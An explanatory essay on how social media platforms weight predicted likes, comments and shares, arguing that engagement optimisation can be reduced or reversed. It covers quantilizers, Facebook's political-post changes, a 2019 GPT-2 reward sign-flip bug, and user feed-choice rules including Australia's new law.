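Platforms can't yet estimate how much a post will teach someone, so they can't rank for or against learning. They do estimate how likely each viewer is to comment on a post or share it, and whoever sets the weights can use those estimates in more than one way. This suggests an argument against any company that says it can't help what its feed promotes:

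1. To raise a quantity deliberately, a ranking system needs an estimate of how each of its choices affects that quantity.
2. The estimate puts the choices in order, from those that raise the quantity most to those that raise it least or lower it.
3. The order works in both directions. The system can pick from the top to raise the quantity, pick from the bottom to lower it, mix the two to hold it steady, or leave the estimate out altogether.
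4. So a company that can optimise its feed for something can also stop doing so, or do the opposite.

In the earlier example with two posts, weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 20 for a share gave post A a score of 0.24 and post B a score of 0.55. If the platform sets the weights for comments and shares to 0, each score is just the chance of a like, which is 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B. Changing those two weights is enough to rank A above B.

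The third step slightly understates the difficulty. A system can raise or lower a quantity just by ranking posts correctly, but to hold the quantity steady it must also estimate the size of each post's effect accurately. If a model predicts twice the true probability of a comment for every post, it still ranks the posts correctly, but a feed designed to draw three comments will draw one and a half. A platform can correct this by monitoring total comments and adjusting the weight, but it can't do the same for loneliness, which it can't measure quickly.

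The ranking is also less reliable at the bottom than at the top, because the model learns mostly from posts that earlier versions of the feed ranked high. This is a bigger problem for a platform that reverses a weight than for one that removes it.

### Four meanings of "not optimising"

Someone who wants a platform to stop optimising for comments and shares could be asking for any of four things.

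| Meaning | What the platform does | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned ranking | Shows the newest post first | None | None |
| Zero weight | Gives comments and shares a weight of 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Negative weight | Gives comments a weight of −10 and shares −20 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| Limited optimisation | Keeps the original weights, but no action can add more than 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

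Dropping learned ranking is the bluntest of these, because it discards the useful predictions along with the harmful ones. For example, Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than its ranked one. Dropping ranking also leaves an incentive to game the feed. Moehring and colleagues point out that chronological feeds reward spam-like behaviour, since an account that posts 20 times a day appears at the top 20 times.

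Setting a prediction's weight to zero removes it and keeps the rest, while a negative weight makes the system avoid posts likely to get the predicted response, as X's formula already does with reports and blocks.

Limited optimisation means that the system still optimises for the quantity, but less strongly than it could. The cap in the table limits how much any one action can contribute. A constraint sets a condition for the whole feed, such as no more than two hostile posts in every ten, and the system can use any ranking that meets it.

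A quantilizer limits how selective the system can be. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016), a paper about how to get useful work from an AI system without having it maximise a flawed measure. It works as follows:

1. Start from a base distribution, meaning an ordinary way of choosing that is reasonably safe. For a feed, this could be picking at random from recent posts by accounts the user follows.
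2. Sort the options by their estimated value.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the base distribution, and pick at random from that part instead of taking the single best option.

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Taylor's guarantee follows directly from this:

average harm with the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the base distribution

This is true for any harm, including one that nobody has thought of or can measure, provided that harm can't be negative.

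The earlier bait example, in which one post in 1,000 has a score 20 points too high, shows the effect.

| Rule | Chance of picking the bait | Average value of the post picked |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 0.1% | 0 |
| Pick at random from the top 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| Pick the highest score | 100% | 0 |

The quantilizer is ten times as likely as random choice to pick the bait, which is exactly the limit, and it still gets a good post nearly every time. It gives up some value for this safety, because the best honest post in the pool would be worth about 3.2 on average.

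The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If 5% of the candidates are bait and the system keeps the top 5%, every post it picks could be bait. Publishers can cause this by flooding the pool with bait, so a quantilizer handles accidental errors much better than deliberate attempts to exploit the ranking.

### What Facebook did with political posts

In 2021, Facebook tried removing "all weight" that raised political posts in its ranking based on predicted comments or shares, according to an internal description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Two other platforms at their workshop said they also modified their ranking for political and health content.

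This shows that a large platform can remove engagement weights from a whole category of posts and keep operating. But changing the weights for one category has a side effect. Suppose posts A and B are both political, and a recipe competes with them for the same place. A viewer has an 8% chance of liking the recipe, a 1% chance of commenting on it and a 0.2% chance of sharing it.

| Post | Original weights | No comment or share weights for political posts |
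|---|---|---|
| Political post B | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Political post A | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Recipe | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If fewer arguments are better, the change puts the political posts in a better order, but it also drops both below the recipe. The platform could avoid this by giving likes on political posts a larger weight, so that politics as a whole kept its share of the feed.

Facebook was able to reduce politics in people's feeds, but this was a poor way to reduce the kind of politics they disliked. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that politics had fallen to less than 3% of what people viewed in their feeds, from about 6% around the 2020 election. It is unclear how much of that fall came from the new weights, because Facebook made other changes too and people lose interest in politics after an election. Facebook also ran a blunter experiment in which it stopped recommending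 political content altogether. According to the Journal, views of established news outlets then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and Zuckerberg dropped the plan in mid-2022.

### A zero weight can still have an effect

A platform can promote divisive posts even if its ranking formula gives divisiveness a weight of zero. Suppose a feed ranks posts only by engagement, and engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with divisiveness (an invented figure). The table shows how engaging and divisive the top 1% of posts are under different formulas, in standard deviations from the average post. It assumes normal distributions and perfect measures of both quantities.

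| Formula | Average engagement | Average divisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 2.67 | 0.80 |
| Engagement − 0.3 × divisiveness | 2.54 | 0 |
| Engagement − divisiveness | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| Minus divisiveness alone | −0.80 | −2.67 |

The first formula has no term for divisiveness, yet the posts it selects are well above average in divisiveness. Even to be neutral in its effects, the platform has to measure divisiveness and give it a negative weight. Doing so here reduces the gain in engagement by about 5%.

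Neutrality reduces engagement more when divisiveness is poorly measured. If a classifier's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true divisiveness, and its errors are unrelated to engagement, the platform needs to put a weight of −0.6 on them for neutrality. The average engagement of the selected posts falls to 2.23, a loss of about 16%.

A platform can also use correlates to its advantage. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, which found that people shared posts about their political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. A platform that reduces the weight on shares should therefore show fewer posts about political opponents, even if it has never tried to detect them. It will also show fewer of the posts that people share because they are useful, such as flood warnings.

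### What is at the other end of the scale

If a platform reversed all the weights in its formula, its feed would become unengaging, but not beneficial. The first post might be a parking notice from a town the user has never visited, ranked first because nobody would like, comment on or share it.

The two-selves model shows why reducing engagement can leave users better or worse off. In the earlier example, people viewed an average of nine items per session on a feed with a moreishness of 0.8. Suppose the platform wants to reduce that average to five, which it can do in two ways.

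| Feed | Average items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 1 |
| No longer moreish | 5 | 5 |
| Still moreish, but interesting for only one item | 5 | −3 |

Both changes reduce engagement by the same amount. The first makes the user much better off, while the second makes the app so bad that the user would stop opening it. A company told only to lower engagement could comply by making its feed dull, which may be the cheapest option.

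An accidental reversal at OpenAI in 2019 had a much worse result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. A coding mistake flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the mistake also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, and the combined result was fluent text. The researchers had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and only noticed when training had finished.

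This is a very clear illustration of the third step, since one mistake turned a system for producing what people liked into one for producing what they most disliked. It also shows that what lies at the opposite end of a scale depends on what the scale measures. A post with the lowest possible number of comments, zero, got no reaction. A post can get a low rating because it is dull or revolting, and a system that minimises ratings will find the revolting posts.

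### Penalties have errors too

A platform that penalises something is still optimising a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to the penalty too. If a hostility classifier is as noisy as the score in the earlier example with normally distributed errors, only half of the apparent reduction in hostility will be real. People who want to insult their opponents will also learn which words the classifier misses.

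People may also be tempted to use penalties against each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found Twitter users reporting and dismissing posts to benefit themselves or a cause. If reports lower a post's ranking, a few hundred organised people can bury a post they dislike even if it breaks no rules. Some platforms limit how much these signals count, or give each user a trust score based partly on whether their earlier reports were honest.

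Another protection is to count negative feedback only when it comes from different kinds of people, which is bridging applied to disapproval. Facebook found in 2022 that this identified low-quality sources well. When the company ranked posts partly by predicted dislikes, survey scores for helping people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and those for leading to useful political discussions by 4.3%. So a well-chosen negative weight can do more than remove bad posts, though these are Facebook's own surveys and don't show whether anybody's understanding improved.

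### Effects that belong to no single post

The argument's first step assumes that a platform estimates the effect of each choice, but the choice may be between whole feeds rather than posts. A company that finds one version of its feed lowers wellbeing can drop that version, but it can't trace the harm to particular posts, so it has no ranking of posts by harm to reverse.

Evidence about the effects of a whole feed can justify undoing a change, but it doesn't show whether the opposite change would help. If raising the weight on replies from 5 to 20 made people unhappier, the sensible response is to return it to 5. Lowering it to −10 might make them happier still, or it might hide their friends' questions and make them lonelier.

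### What survives for engagement and for divisiveness

Most of the argument holds for engagement. Platforms measure it, predict it for each post and choose how much weight to give it, so a company that says it can't stop optimising for comments is wrong about what its software can do. The company may be right that it would lose users and money by stopping, but that is a separate claim, and the public can ask for evidence of how much it would lose. The argument doesn't show what should replace engagement, or that a feed with less of it would be better for anyone.

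Divisiveness is harder, because the first step only covers quantities that somebody raises on purpose. A feed can make people more hostile even if the system that ranks its posts has no estimate of hostility. Evidence that a feed promotes angry posts is therefore not evidence that the company has a measure of anger that it could choose to lower instead.

A company can build a classifier for divisive posts. Piccardi and colleagues did this from outside X with a browser extension, and used the ratings to make people's feelings towards the other party warmer or colder. A company with direct access to the feed could do at least as much. It could also reduce the weight on replies or shares, which doesn't require judging anyone's politics. Not knowing which posts are divisive was a fairly good excuse when classifiers could barely tell an argument from an insult. That excuse is weak now, at least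 for openly hostile posts, though it is still reasonable for a polite post with a misleading chart.

Being able to change a feed doesn't give a company a reason to do it. Facebook could predict which posts people would call bad for the world, but it chose the weaker of two penalties for them because the stronger one reduced visits. Ability does matter for responsibility, since a company can fairly be blamed only for what it could have done differently. But a regulator who shows that a platform can change its feed still has to explain what the platform should change it to, and why the platform would comply.

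### Leaving the choice to users

Users could choose what their feeds optimise if companies won't and governments shouldn't. This is technically possible because a platform applies the weights at the end of the ranking process and can use different weights for different people.

Few people use the controls they have. When Twitter let people leave its algorithmic feed, between 1% and 10% did. According to Meta documents from 2022, young users told the company that trying to change their notification settings was "overwhelming". Better design can increase the use of controls. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it had raised use by as much as ten times through methods such as prompting people at particular moments, though a tenfold increase from 1% would still leave 90% of people with the default.

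Plain-language settings may be less of a chore. In December 2025 Instagram began to show American users the topics it thought they liked in Reels and let them edit the list, and in 2026 Facebook began to let users make requests in their own words. But a request can only work if the system can estimate what the user asked for. "Less football" is easy, and "fewer posts that start arguments" is feasible because the platform already predicts replies. If somebody asks for posts that will make them wiser, the system has no good way to estimate that, but it can still rearrange the feed and give the impression that it has complied. The company also decides how much weight the request gets relative to predicted comments.

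Governments have started to require a simpler choice. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 American states in 2023 and 2024, more than a dozen of which became law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users switch off recommendations based on personal data. Regulators complained that platforms didn't make this simple enough, according to The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules*. Platforms can also still rank by engagement when a user has switched these recommendations off, because they can show everyone the posts with the most comments without using personal data.

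Australia's Parliament passed a different kind of law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The Act mostly concerns harmful content and design, but it also provides for a choice of feed. In September, the government announced that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask whether they wanted their default feed to include personalised recommendations or show only the accounts they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My Feed, My Way*, 2026). Communications minister Anika Wells told ABC News Australia that this goes further than the European rule because users can reject recommendations instead of just getting another feed to choose from (PetaPixel, *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social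 Media Algorithms*, 2026).

The new choice isn't available yet. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the law lets the minister specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work, and the government is still consulting on those rules. The broader duty has a 12-month transition. The maximum penalty for breaching it is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The law may not last. Opposition leader Angus Taylor calls it "a blank check for political censorship" and has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. He objects mainly to the duty to prevent harm, which is a weak argument against letting people choose their own feed.

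It is hard to predict how many Australians will turn personalised recommendations off. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, only one in five said they would, according to The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds*. UA.News' *Australia proposes switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations on social media*, relaying a BBC report, mentions an Australian survey in which almost half of people were willing to, although about two-thirds of Generation Z would keep the recommendations. Both surveys probably overstate how many will, since people say they would change many settings that they never touch. But a notification that asks everyone to choose should reach far more people than a button in a menu.

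Campaigners wanted the unranked feed to be the default. The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, had called for a rule requiring platforms to get users' explicit consent before showing them algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. Pearlman's (2026) *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* reports that most experts also preferred this approach. An unranked default would affect more people than an opt-out, just as Meta's default for hiding like counts affected more people. But a default should suit most people who never think about it, and there is little evidence that a following-only feed does. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said that people may even see fewer posts from friends without algorithmic ranking. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but it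 is plausible, because shops and news pages post more often than most people's friends do.

Platforms also object that people say they want an unranked feed but use it less when they get it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, asks whether lower use would be such a bad thing. People who use their phones more than they want to could benefit from a feed that is easier to put down. Neither a fall nor a rise in use shows whether people are better off.

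Moehring and colleagues think that today's default and a chronological feed are not the only options. The argument about reversibility supports them, because a company that can compute a score with one set of weights can compute it with several. They propose that every platform offer a choice of recommender systems, at least one of them designed for long-term value to the user, and that minors get such a system by default. This requires a measure of long-term value, and no platform has a convincing one. A more modest version would let people set the weights on predicted comments and shares to zero while keeping the spam filters, quality scores and posts from strangers. It needs no new measurements, and Facebook has already done much the same for political posts.

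The Australian plan might not even do that much. GeekRadar points out that choosing to see only followed accounts determines whose posts can appear but not their order. Unless the final rules also cover the order, a platform could offer the new feed and still put the posts most likely to start an argument at the top.
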